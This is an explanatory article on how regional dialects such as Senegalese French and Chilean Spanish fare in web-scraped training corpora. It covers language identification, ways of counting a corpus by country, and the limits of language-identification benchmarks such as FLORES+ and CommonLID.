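# Regional dialects in web-scraped training data, and how language-identification benchmarks can hide their absence

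## Dialects, web corpora and language identification

Large language models learn mostly from text that their developers copy from the public web. A model's pretraining corpus, the collection it first trains on, can hold billions of pages, so developers use software to sort them by language. This sorting is called language identification (LID), and the program that does it is an identifier. An identifier gives each text one label, such as French, without recording whether the French came from Paris or Dakar.

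Regional dialects are hard to track in web-scraped training data. Pages in Senegalese French or Chilean Spanish may be rare on the web, mislabeled, or removed in later cleaning. The usual language-identification benchmarks give all French one label and all Spanish another, so a good score does not rule out any of these problems.

### Dialects and standard writing

Traditionally, a dialect is a regional or local variety of a language. In their survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024) place most dialect differences in spelling, syntax and vocabulary. When the region is a country, the dialect is usually called a national variety. Some dialects differ much more than others. Speakers of the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese may not understand each other at all, while a Parisian can read a Dakar newspaper and find only an occasional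 word unfamiliar.

*Quelques remarques sur les particularités du lexique français au Sénégal* (Holeš, 2011) takes its examples of Senegalese French from a Senegalese news site. An *essencerie* is a petrol station, from *essence* (petrol) and the ending that French uses for shops. *Dibiterie* adds the same ending to *dibi*, meat grilled over a wood fire, a word from Wolof, the language most Senegalese speak. Other words have the usual French spelling but a different meaning. A *garage* in Senegal can be a station for buses and shared taxis, and a *douche*, elsewhere a shower, can be a toilet. One of the news sentences, from 2009, lists a *dibiterie* among the targets of an attack, and the other 24 of its 25 words could appear in any French newspaper.

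Chilean Spanish differs most regularly from standard Spanish in its verbs. Chileans often say *tú sabíh* and *hablái* instead of *tú sabes* ("you know") and *hablas* ("you speak"), a pattern linguists call verbal voseo. In *Alternancia y variación de formas verbales tuteantes y voseantes en el español*, Fernández-Mallat recorded 20 people from Santiago in conversation with relatives and friends. They used the Chilean ending in 336 (87%) of the 386 verbs that could have taken it. Earlier studies of Chilean radio and television found that speakers preferred the standard ending. The Chilean form has carried a stigma since the nineteenth century, when the grammarian Andrés Bello condemned it, and speakers who avoid it on air probably avoid it in most writing too. Chile also has its own vocabulary. *It's the same but not the same* (2025), a test of language models on varieties of Spanish, includes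 *weón*, a familiar word for a friend, and *bombilla*, which means a drinking straw in Chile and a light bulb in Spain.

*Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (De la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to separate documents from Spain and documents from Latin America. Voseo of any kind appeared in 32 of every 1,000 documents that the program placed firmly in Latin America, while *vosotros*, the informal plural "you" of Spain, appeared in 175 of every 1,000 that it placed firmly in Spain. Of the Latin American sentences that the team then selected for training, 5.6% had an explicit regional feature. This count leaves out voseo because the team wanted a neutral Spanish and had already discarded documents with it. The program was reliable on whole documents but close to random on single sentences. A page may well contain a clue to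 its origin somewhere, but most of its sentences don't.

### From crawl to training

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of turning web pages into the public training corpus of the same name. The pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that downloads public web pages and releases the copies as snapshots. FineWeb2 uses 96 snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. Pages that the crawler never visited cannot enter the corpus at a later stage. The builders first removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then ran a program to extract the readable text from each page's code.

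The builders next used one language identifier to set aside every document scored as English with a confidence of at least 0.65, about 40% of the total, because an earlier corpus already covered English. They sorted the rest with a second identifier, GlotLID, and from then on processed each label's documents separately, with their own settings. For each label, they set the minimum confidence score at one standard deviation below the median, but never lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.9, and discarded documents that scored below it.

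The next step is deduplication, in which a program finds clusters of nearly identical documents and keeps one from each. Most teams do this last because it takes so much computation, but the FineWeb2 team did it before quality filtering so that they could compare filters fairly. The quality filters are simple rules, adjusted to each language, that remove pages with faults such as heavy repetition. The remaining text came to 20 terabytes, or about 5 billion documents. To train a model, developers cut the text into short pieces called tokens and adjust the model until it predicts each next token well.

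Penedo and colleagues checked their choices by training small models on each of nine languages, including French, and found that the stages raised the models' test scores. The French scores cover the language as a whole, so a filter could raise them and still remove much of the text from one French-speaking country. The order of the stages also matters, because every stage after identification depends on the label. If a Chilean page is labelled Galician, the settings for Galician determine whether it stays.

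### How an identifier assigns a label

*Automatic Language Identification in Texts*, a survey by Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues (2018), describes the usual design of a language identifier in four parts. The designer chooses a way to represent text, builds a model of each language from labelled examples, and defines a score for how well a new document matches each language. The system then labels the document with the single highest-scoring language, so it cannot label a document as partly French.

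Most large corpora rely on fastText-style language identifiers, named after an open-source text classifier. More elaborate neural identifiers are too slow for billions of pages. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023) reports that its fastText identifier labelled 206,448 lines in 22.4 seconds on an ordinary server without graphics chips.

The program breaks each word into character n-grams, which are runs of a few neighbouring letters. In runs of three, *essencerie* becomes ess, sse, sen, enc, nce, cer, eri and rie. During training the program has learned a vector, a list of numbers, for each n-gram. As *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes the calculation, the vectors of a word's n-grams add up to a vector for the word (a frequent word also has a vector of its own), and the average of the word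 vectors, v, represents the text. Each language L in the label set has a vector b(L) as well. Its score is the product of the two:

s(L) = b(L) · v

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(L) = exp(s(L)) / Σ exp(s(K)), where the sum runs over every language K in the label set.

Some dialect words do no harm because their n-grams also appear in the standard language. All eight n-grams of *essencerie* occur in *essence* or *épicerie* (grocery), two everyday French words, so it should count as evidence for French. The Chilean *sabíh* contains bíh, which standard Spanish doesn't use, but averaging over words limits the effect in longer texts. One word contributes a twenty-fifth of the average in a 25-word news sentence but a third in a three-word comment, and informal comments are where one would expect to find *sabíh*.

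A dialect can also lower the probability of a label without changing the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text scores 6 for French, 3 for Occitan and 2 for Catalan. The probability of French is then 0.94. If unfamiliar spellings lower the French score to 4 and don't affect the others, French is still the most likely label, but its probability falls to 0.67. CC-100, an older multilingual corpus, kept documents with a probability above 0.5, and would have kept this one. mC4 required 0.7 and would have dropped it, although the label was right.

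Softmax divides all the probability among the languages on an identifier's list, so text in a language missing from the list still gets a label, often that of a close relative. *GlotLID* (2023) calls this an out-of-model cousin error, and its identifier has 1,832 labels partly to reduce such errors.

### Measuring an identifier

Developers test identifiers on texts whose language they already know, and compare the labels with the truth. Here is an invented result for an identifier with three labels:

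| True language | Labelled French | Labelled Spanish | Labelled Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (1,000 texts) | 950 | 10 | 40 |
| Spanish (1,000 texts) | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Wolof (100 texts) | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Recall is the share of texts truly in a language that receive its label. It is 950 out of 1,000, or 0.95, for French and 80 out of 100, or 0.80, for Wolof. Precision is the share of texts given a language's label that are truly in that language. The French column adds up to 980, so precision is 950/980, or 0.97, for French, and it is 80/120, or 0.67, for Wolof. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower one. It is 0.96 for French, 0.99 for Spanish and 0.73 for Wolof. The macro-average of F1, which counts each language equally however many texts it has, is 0.89. The share of all labels that are correct is higher, at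 0.96, because most of the texts are in the two large languages.

Precision, unlike recall, depends on the mix of languages in the texts. Suppose the same identifier, with the same error rates, sorts a crawl with 100,000 French texts and still only 100 in Wolof. It labels 4,000 of the French texts (4%) as Wolof, along with 80 of the real Wolof texts, so its precision for Wolof falls from 0.67 to 0.02. Penedo and colleagues found this problem in real corpora, where pages from a large related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's corpus.

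Recall is more useful than precision for a dialect with no separate label. An auditor can collect texts from Senegal that are known to be French and count how many receive the French label. Precision for Senegalese French is undefined until a program outputs a Senegalese French label.

### Language codes

Most identifiers take their labels from ISO 639-3 or a related standard of language codes. ISO 639-3 gives each language a three-letter code, so French is fra and Spanish is spa wherever the writer lives. FineWeb2 adds a code for the script, which separates Arabic in Arabic letters from Arabic in Latin letters, but has no code for the country. Longer tags can include the country, such as fr-SN for French in Senegal and es-CL for Spanish in Chile, but identifiers rarely output them. When de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues wanted to separate Spain's Spanish from Latin America's, they started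 from 250.9 million documents in the MADLAD-400 web corpus, all labeled simply as Spanish, and had to work out the region themselves.

Whether a variety has its own language code depends little on how much it differs from related varieties. Senegalese and Gambian Wolof have separate codes, wol and wof, although their speakers understand each other (*Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, 2026). Arabic has a general code, ara, as well as arb for Modern Standard Arabic, arz for Egyptian Arabic and codes for other varieties.

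Separate codes for dialects can make text harder to label. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties. Of the 67,625 lines that more than one person labelled, 2,137 received conflicting labels, and over half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. Some lines fit both labels. Standard written French or Spanish would probably raise the same problem, since many sentences aren't specific to one country.

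Jauhiainen and colleagues note that the same algorithms and features work for languages, varieties and dialects, though similar classes are harder to separate. A system that labels varieties can still provide an estimate for the whole language, because a user can add up the probabilities of its varieties.

### How a dialect goes missing

A dialect can be absent from web-scraped data because little of it is online or because the crawler did not collect it. People in Santiago often use voseo in conversation, but those conversations don't appear on web pages. In Senegal, people speak mostly Wolof, while the press and the state write in French. A better language identifier cannot recover text that the crawl does not contain, so an audit has to begin by counting the text collected from each country.

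Language identifiers can mislabel dialect text even when a web crawl has collected it. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which identifiers did worse on African-American English than on standard English and sometimes failed to recognise it as English. Similarly, de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues report that a widely used fastText identifier labels Asturian and Aragonese, two of Spain's smaller languages, as Spanish. These cases show that the error occurs, but not how often it affects Senegalese French or Chilean Spanish. Measuring that requires texts known to come from Senegal and Chile.

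Later steps, such as a confidence threshold or a quality rule, can still remove correctly labelled text. The finished corpus doesn't show whether a page is missing because a filter removed it or because nobody wrote it. Telling the two apart requires comparing the corpus before and after filtering, which is possible for FineWeb2 because Penedo and colleagues also released the unfiltered version.

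Finally, a dialect can survive every step and still have little effect, because its text is unlabelled and far outnumbered by text from elsewhere. The translation model that de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues started from has a single tag for Spanish. When translating a sentence about leaving a mobile phone in the car, it used *teléfono celular*, as a Latin American would, and *coche*, as a Spaniard would.

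## Counting how much of a corpus comes from each country

To count a corpus by country, an auditor first has to decide where each page came from. Few pages include that information in their text, so most counts rely on the web address. Text is geo-referenced when metadata such as an address or coordinates ties it to a place.

### Country domains

The simplest method assigns each web page to a country by its country domain, an address ending that belongs to one country, such as .sn for Senegal or .cl for Chile, then adds up each country's words or documents. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, applied it to 81.5 billion web pages that Common Crawl collected from 2014 to 2017. They assumed that someone in Canada wrote each page under .ca, but not that the writer grew up there.

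The method misses every page on a generic domain such as .com, including Seneweb, a large Senegalese news site, and the Chilean newspapers *La Tercera* and *El Mercurio*. How much it misses varies by country, because Estonians use their country's domain heavily while Americans seldom use .us. North America has 4.8% of the world's people but supplied only 1.4% of the words in this corpus. In *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, Dunn (2021) attributes this mostly to the low use of .us.

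Some countries let anyone in the world buy a web address with their domain ending. Dunn and Adams left out .ai, .fm, .io, .ly, .ag and .tv for this reason, so Libya (.ly) is missing from their count. Colombia's .co is harder to handle because Colombians use it too. Sumpter (2010), in *Colombia Internet country code to be the new .com*, reported that more than 39,000 companies had applied for a .co address in about six months, with BMW, Nike and Sony among the brands interested. By October 2025 there were over 3.3 million .co addresses, according to Finance Colombia's *Registry.co Takes Over As Operator of Colombia's .CO Internet Top Level Domain* (2025). De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues excluded .co from their Latin American domains, which loses real Colombian text. Dunn and Adams do not list .co among their exclusions, so their South American total probably includes companies with no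 connection to Colombia.

The writer may also be from another country. A Senegalese student in Paris may post on a .fr site, and a newspaper in Dakar may print a news agency's report from Paris. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues measured this kind of error for Spain. They read 116 documents from Spanish domains and judged 19 to be Latin American. The sample over-represented doubtful documents, so they corrected for that and estimated the true share at 5.2%. An error of that size hardly affects a count for Spain, but misplaced pages could make up much of the total for a country with little text of its own.

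Country domains are also no help with varieties inside a country, such as African-American English.

### Variety classifiers

A variety classifier guesses which national variety of a known language a text is in. Its builders train it on pages with country domains, using the domain as the label, and then run it on pages from generic domains.

Cristina España-Bonet and Alberto Barrón-Cedeño used this method for *el Corpus del Español REAL* (CEREAL), whose documents come from Common Crawl through another corpus, OSCAR. The first part has 13.4 million documents with country labels taken from their web addresses. In the second part, a classifier labeled another 27.7 million documents as Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Spain or mixed, so a Peruvian page there cannot get a Peruvian label.

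| Country | Documents placed by address | Share | Documents placed by classifier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5,714,316 | 42.5% | 15,689,557 | 56.7% |
| Mexico | 2,443,404 | 18.2% | 3,314,396 | 12.0% |
| Argentina | 1,969,559 | 14.6% | 2,713,759 | 9.8% |
| Chile | 1,115,516 | 8.3% | 1,095,185 | 4.0% |
| Other countries, or mixed | 2,206,360 | 16.4% | 4,866,901 | 17.6% |

Without the classifier, a count based on addresses alone would have missed about half of the documents from Chile and nearly three quarters of those from Spain. Chile's share of the second part is only half its share of the first. This may be because Chileans use generic domains less than Spaniards do, or because the classifier put some Chilean pages under Spain or the mixed class. The totals aren't enough to tell which. The first part has only 21,746 documents from the United States, fewer than from Panama,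 although tens of millions of Americans speak Spanish. This again reflects how rarely American sites use .us.

If Chilean pages often mention Santiago, a classifier trained on pages labelled by their web addresses may learn the city's name and nothing about Chilean Spanish. To guard against this, De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues deleted capitalised words, numbers and web addresses from the text before training. They then tested their classifier, which separates Spain from Latin America, on websites it had not seen. Of the documents it scored at 0.9 or higher for Spain, 96% were on Spanish domains, but it missed 26% of the documents from those domains. With the threshold at 0.5, 92% of the documents it assigned to Spain were on Spanish domains, and it missed only 7%. The count for a country therefore depends partly on the threshold the auditor chooses.

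Even with a strict threshold, the generic domains held most of the text. Of the 71.1 million documents selected as Spain's Spanish, at most 29.3 million were on Spain's own domains.

CEREAL also provides some evidence that country labels capture real differences in language. Spanish vocabulary varies by region; for example, *elote*, *choclo* and *mazorca* all mean corn. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained word vectors on each country's text and used them to match English words with their Spanish equivalents in country-specific dictionaries. Vectors from the same country as the dictionary gave the best results, better even than vectors trained on all the Spanish text combined.

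### What counts as a fair share

A count means little until the auditor compares it with something. The representation ratio is a place's share of the corpus divided by its share of a comparison population:

representation ratio = share of corpus / share of comparison population

A ratio of 1 means that a place's share of the text equals its share of the population. In the web corpus of Dunn and Adams, Western Europe supplied 14.6% of the words and had 5.7% of the world's people, so its ratio is 14.6 / 5.7, or about 2.6. For a dialect, both shares should refer to a single language. The ratio for Senegalese French is Senegal's share of the French text divided by its share of the comparison population for French.

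The obvious population to compare a corpus against is everyone who speaks the language. There are more than 321 million French speakers, a number that *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) attributes almost entirely to population growth in Africa. By this standard, a large and growing share of French text should come from African countries, even if people there publish little. The standard suits a developer who wants a model to serve everyone who might use it. But the number of speakers depends on how much French a person must know to be counted, which matters in a country like Senegal, where most people speak Wolof at home.

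Another choice is to count only the speakers who are online. This number is closer to the number of people who could have written the pages. But it adjusts for poor internet access, so a country where few people are online can have a ratio of 1 and almost no text.

An auditor can also compare the corpus with everything that people in the country have put on the web. This tests only the crawler and the filters. Nobody has a complete list of the web, so in practice the auditor has to use the raw crawl, which tests only the filters.

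The choice of baseline can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a country has 4% of a language's speakers, 2% of its online speakers, 1% of its web text and 1% of a corpus. The country's ratio is 0.25 against all speakers, 0.5 against online speakers and 1 against web text. The corpus represents the country fairly relative to its web text, but a model trained on it would get only a quarter of the text that the country's share of speakers would justify.

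### Web text against population

Dunn and Adams compared two corpora with United Nations population figures for 199 countries. Their web corpus had 16.65 billion words from 166 countries after cleaning. Their Twitter corpus had 4.14 billion words, which they collected between 2017 and early 2019 by searching within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities. They did not search for words in any particular language, because that would have favoured places where it is spoken.

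They then calculated the correlation between the number of words from each country and its population. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. They also tried adjusting the population for internet access and, separately, for income (GDP per person).

| Corpus | Population | Adjusted for internet access | Adjusted for income |
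|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Twitter | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

In their summary, Dunn and Adams report correlations of 0.49 for the web and 0.60 for Twitter. These are the highest for each corpus, and each depends on a different adjustment to the population figures. With unadjusted population, both correlations are 0.39. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about a quarter for 0.49 and a little over a third for 0.60. The two corpora were also almost uncorrelated with each other (0.05), so an auditor cannot use a country's share of Twitter to estimate its share of the web.

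The largest reported mismatch is India's. Subtracting each country's share of the world's population from its share of the corpus gives India −17.3 percentage points on the web and −14.2 on Twitter. Estonia's result on the web was +2.9. Subtraction emphasizes gaps for large countries, whereas dividing the corpus share by the population share gives small countries equal weight. That ratio on the web was below 0.05 for India, which had about 18% of the world's people, and above 100 for Estonia, which has about 0.02%.

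*Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) describes a much larger version of the web corpus, the Corpus of Global Language Use, which has 423 billion words from 158 countries. The text comes from 147 billion pages that Common Crawl collected between March 2014 and June 2019. To avoid counting text that sites copy from one another, Dunn removed any paragraph that occurred more than once in the same period of the crawl. The table gives some regional shares from both versions and the ratios calculated from them.

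| Region | Share of population | Share of smaller corpus | Ratio | Share of larger corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 2.6 | 33.7% | 5.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 15.3% | 6.4 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.3 | 12.2% | 2.5 |
| South America without Brazil | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 | 5.3% | 1.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 1.4% | 0.14 |
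| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.12 | 3.6% | 0.15 |

Both versions use country domains and the same source, but North America is under-represented in one and over-represented in the other. The country-by-country correlation between them is only 0.29. Dunn explains that the larger version draws on more pages, handles non-Latin scripts better and has a higher limit on pages per country. Such a limit, which kept the corpus to a manageable size, affects the ratio as much as what people wrote.

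Sub-Saharan Africa's text grew about fourteenfold between the versions, from 425 million words to 5.9 billion, while its share of the corpus fell by almost half. Both changes matter for training, because a model has more text from the region to learn from, but that text makes up a smaller part of its training data.

The best predictor of a country's word count in the larger corpus was its online population weighted by income, with a correlation of 0.57. But this is a poor measure of a country's fair share of the text, because weighting by income favors rich countries.

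Dunn's tables give word totals by region and by language (26.2 billion for French and 38.7 billion for Spanish) but have no figures for Senegal or Chile. The files are sorted into folders by region, country and language, so anyone who downloads the corpus can add up the French words for Senegal. The total would describe the web as of mid-2019.

### Counting dialect words instead of places

An auditor can also count words specific to one variety, without working out where each text comes from. *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) did this for American and British English in six pretraining corpora. It used 1,813 word pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 are different words for the same thing (*vacation* and *holiday*). For each pair, it divided the count of the American form by the total count of both forms, then combined the results.

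Word pairs miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so they also designed a score called DiAlign. It takes every run of two to five words in a text, discarding runs that contain a name or consist only of very common words such as *of* and *the*. It then looks up how often each remaining phrase g occurs in American and in British books, using Google's counts, and ignores phrases missing from either. With f(US) and f(UK) for the two frequencies, each phrase has a direction and a weight:

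direction(g) = log₂( f(US) / f(UK) )

weight(g) = |f(US) − f(UK)| / ( f(US) + f(UK) )

The direction is positive for phrases more common in American books and negative for phrases more common in British ones. The weight is close to 0 when the two frequencies are similar, and the score gives extra weight to phrases that contain a word from the 1,813 pairs. Each phrase adds its direction times its weight, ignoring the minus sign, to the American or British total. The probability that the text is American is the American total divided by the sum of both totals.

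An invented text contains two phrases and no words from the pairs. One phrase is three times as common in American books, so its direction is 1.58, its weight is 0.5 and its contribution is 0.79. The other is twice as common in British books and contributes 1 × 0.33 = 0.33. The probability of American English is 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.33), or about 0.70.

| Corpus | American spelling | American vocabulary | Texts that DiAlign labelled American |
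|---|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

American forms are more common than British ones in every corpus on every measure. Nayeem and Rafiei tested the word counts against an equal split between the two varieties and found a statistically significant difference in all six corpora. But an equal split is a debatable comparison. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a corpus in proportion to those two populations would be about 83% American, more than most of these are. However, British spelling is also the norm in India, Nigeria and many other countries. If their English speakers are counted too, the expected American share is much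 lower and the corpora do lean American.

The main limit of counting words is that it measures a standard of writing, so it cannot replace a count by country. A page with *colour* in it could come from London, Lagos or Delhi. The method would also be hard to repeat for French or Spanish varieties. Nayeem and Rafiei chose American and British English partly because Google's book counts separate only those two.

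### Recent counts for Spanish and French

Chile has about 20 million of the world's 500 million or so native Spanish speakers, or 4%. It supplied 8.3% of the documents that CEREAL placed by web address, about twice its share of speakers, and 4.0% of those that the classifier placed, about equal to its share. By either measure, text from Chile is not scarce relative to the number of Chileans. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues capped Chile, Mexico and Argentina to stop the three from dominating their Latin American selection.

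However, many of those documents may contain no recognisably Chilean Spanish, so the type of page matters too. The older Corpus del Español, which has two billion words from 21 countries, has separate counts for blogs, which supply about half of its Argentine words. Voseo is more likely to appear in blogs than on government sites, so an auditor who has a country total should split it by type of page.

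España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño released a second version of CEREAL in January 2025. It has about a terabyte of text, almost ten times as much as the first, and adds sites from the regional endings .cat, .eus and .gal, for Catalonia, the Basque Country and Galicia, which will raise Spain's total. The country figures on the project's page still come from the first version. The 2026 index by de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues divides Spanish only into Spain and Latin America.

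French is less well documented, with apparently no published count by country for any recent corpus. FineWeb2 contains 332 million French documents, about 7% of its total, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), but its published statistics don't break them down by country. FineWeb2 keeps the URL of every document, so counting the pages under .sn would be a quick way to get a minimum for Senegal, though it would miss sites like Seneweb that are not under .sn. A fuller count needs a classifier that distinguishes varieties of French, which would probably be harder to build than one for Spanish because Senegalese news text has so few local words.

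## What language-identification benchmarks do not measure

A count by country starts from pages that an identifier has labelled French or Spanish. If the identifier misses more pages from Senegal than from France, the count for Senegal is too low. Developers usually judge this risk by the identifier's score on a benchmark, a published test set. These scores are very high for French. OpenLID, the identifier from *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, has an F1 of 0.995.

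Whether a benchmark's French score holds for Senegal depends on the texts used to compute it. An auditor can read a few dozen of the benchmark's French lines and find out who wrote them and whether their labels record a country.

### What the test sets contain

The 0.995 comes from FLORES-200, a machine translation benchmark whose current, extended version is FLORES+. Researchers took sentences from 842 articles on English-language Wikimedia projects (Wikipedia and its sister sites), and professional translators translated each sentence into 204 languages. Every French sentence in the benchmark is therefore a translation from English in an encyclopedic style. A translator from Dakar and one from Lyon would probably write much the same thing, and the label doesn't record the translator's country.

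The UDHR set has only about 90 lines per language, taken from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations has one official French text and one official Spanish text of the declaration for all countries. Bible translations cover far more languages, because the Bible is almost the only text available in many small languages. WiLI, from 2018, uses paragraphs from Wikipedia, which has one French edition and one Spanish edition for editors everywhere.

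| Test set | Text | Writers | Language varieties | Labels for French | Labels for Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Sentences from Wikimedia articles | Professional translators | 222 | 1 | 1 |
| UDHR | A legal declaration | Official and volunteer translators | 374 | 1 | 1 |
| Bible | Scripture | Bible translators | 1,144 | 1 | 1 |
| WiLI | Wikipedia paragraphs | Volunteer editors | 235 | 1 | 1 |
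| CommonLID | Lines from web pages | Anyone with a web page | 109 | 1 | 1 |

Benchmark labels can be wrong. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) investigates why an earlier version of OpenLID labelled 31% of the UDHR's Occitan lines as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. The Occitan part contained seven translations, only three of which were in Occitan. The other four were in Francoprovençal, a separate Romance language that the identifier had no label for.

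### CommonLID

CommonLID is the test set closest to what goes into a pretraining corpus, because its lines come from the web. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran three identifiers (fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID) on documents from two Common Crawl snapshots, one from 2024 and one from 2025. After a simple filter removed short and noisy documents, they sampled up to 1,000 documents per language for each snapshot and identifier, and added up to 4,000 per language from MADLAD-400. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, each chose a language they knew and highlighted the lines written in it.

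The resulting dataset has 373,230 lines, averaging 215.5 characters each. Uzbek has the most lines, 43,189, while French has 3,233 and Spanish 4,236. The team then tested eight identifiers on CommonLID and five older test sets. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 for four of the six sets, counting only the languages each identifier covers. The last column averages over all 109 varieties, with a score of zero for any the identifier doesn't cover.

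| Identifier | FLORES+ | UDHR | Bible | CommonLID | CommonLID, all varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 81.7 | 73.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 42.8 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 95.9 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
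| AfroLID | 67.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

On CommonLID, two of the eight identifiers score in the 70s, four in the 60s and two below 60. GlotLID scores 68.6 on CommonLID, compared with 96.5 on FLORES+.

Part of that fall probably comes from how CommonLID is built, not from the difficulty of web text. Polish, Irish, Acehnese and Ancient Greek have one line each, and a macro-average gives each of them the same weight as Uzbek. If an identifier labels the single Polish line correctly but also labels three lines in other languages as Polish, its precision for Polish is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4, even though Polish is easy to recognise. The FLORES+ and CommonLID averages also cover different sets of languages.

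The published table has no separate score for French or Spanish, but the paper lists some of GlotLID's errors. GlotLID labelled "Le magazine des sites Calvin Klein® Established 1978" as Northern Sotho, a language of South Africa, and a Spanish listing for a Peugeot pepper mill as Finnish. Brand names and numbers probably caused both errors. A low score on CommonLID therefore shows that an identifier has trouble with web pages, but it isn't evidence about dialects.

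CommonLID is limited in what it can show about dialects partly because its team used existing identifiers to find candidate texts. Suppose all of those identifiers label a page of informal Senegalese French as Wolof. A volunteer who had chosen French would never see the page. It could still get in if a Wolof speaker marked its French lines, but CommonLID has no Wolof lines at all. The French that existing identifiers handle worst is therefore the least likely to be in the test, so recall on the French lines in the test will be higher than recall on French web text as a whole.

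Ortiz Suarez and colleagues call this a key limitation. They argue that volunteers could not be expected to read random web pages until they found their own language. That is a good reason for a language with few pages online, but a much weaker one for French. They also note that fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID were used to help choose the texts they were later tested on.

The second choice was how to score the eight identifiers, which use different labels. The team cut each label at its first hyphen or underscore, which turns en-US into en, and converted what remained to ISO 639-3. This is sensible for comparing languages, but if an identifier could output es-CL for Chile and es-ES for Spain, both would become spa. Its score would be the same whether it got the country right on every line or on none.

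The team also tested four OpenAI models by asking them to name the language of a text, with no examples or further training. To limit the cost, they used a sample of 15,000 texts from all the test sets combined.

| System | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 widely covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
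| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the 76 languages and was 24 points behind on African languages. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample includes Bible text, which makes up most of GlotLID's training data for many small languages. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The comparison did not test whether GPT-5 can recognize dialects. Unlike an ordinary identifier, a language model can be asked whether a text sounds Chilean, but the team asked only for the language.

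### When the test text is also training text

An identifier does better on texts it saw in training. Franc's developers trained it on the UDHR, where it scores 95.9, the best of the eight identifiers. It scores only 61.3 on CommonLID and 52.1 on the Bible. OpenLID-v2 and GlotLID use the same kind of fastText classifier, yet on Bible text OpenLID-v2 scores 44.6 and GlotLID 93.0. Training data probably explains much of the difference.

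Overlap between test and training data can be hard to remove. Fedorova and colleagues wanted to test on a set of news articles in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian that was also in the training data of both OpenLID and GlotLID. They deleted the shared texts and tested OpenLID again. It scored above 90, much better than on any other test of these languages. They concluded that the deletion had failed, perhaps because the two copies were split into sentences differently, and left the OpenLID result out.

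OpenLID's training data includes WiLI, so WiLI is a poor test for it. The auditor should check whether each test set appears in the identifier's list of training sources. This can be done for OpenLID, GlotLID and Franc, but not for CLD2 or fastText, whose developers have not released their training data.

### Changes of domain

Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight identifiers in *DIVERS-Bench* on five domains, or kinds of text: FLORES sentences, children's stories, tweets, sentences from a speech-recording project, and SMOL, a set of professional translations into lesser-known languages. One of the identifiers, ConLID, is based on fastText and uses a training method meant to help with unfamiliar domains. The results below are for the three strongest identifiers on three of the domains.

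| Identifier | FLORES, all languages | FLORES, covered languages | SMOL, all languages | SMOL, covered languages | Tweets, all languages | Tweets, covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 93.3 | 95.7 | 64.6 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| ConLID | 94.1 | 95.5 | 61.6 | 86.2 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| OpenLID | 86.8 | 92.7 | 46.1 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 67.2 |

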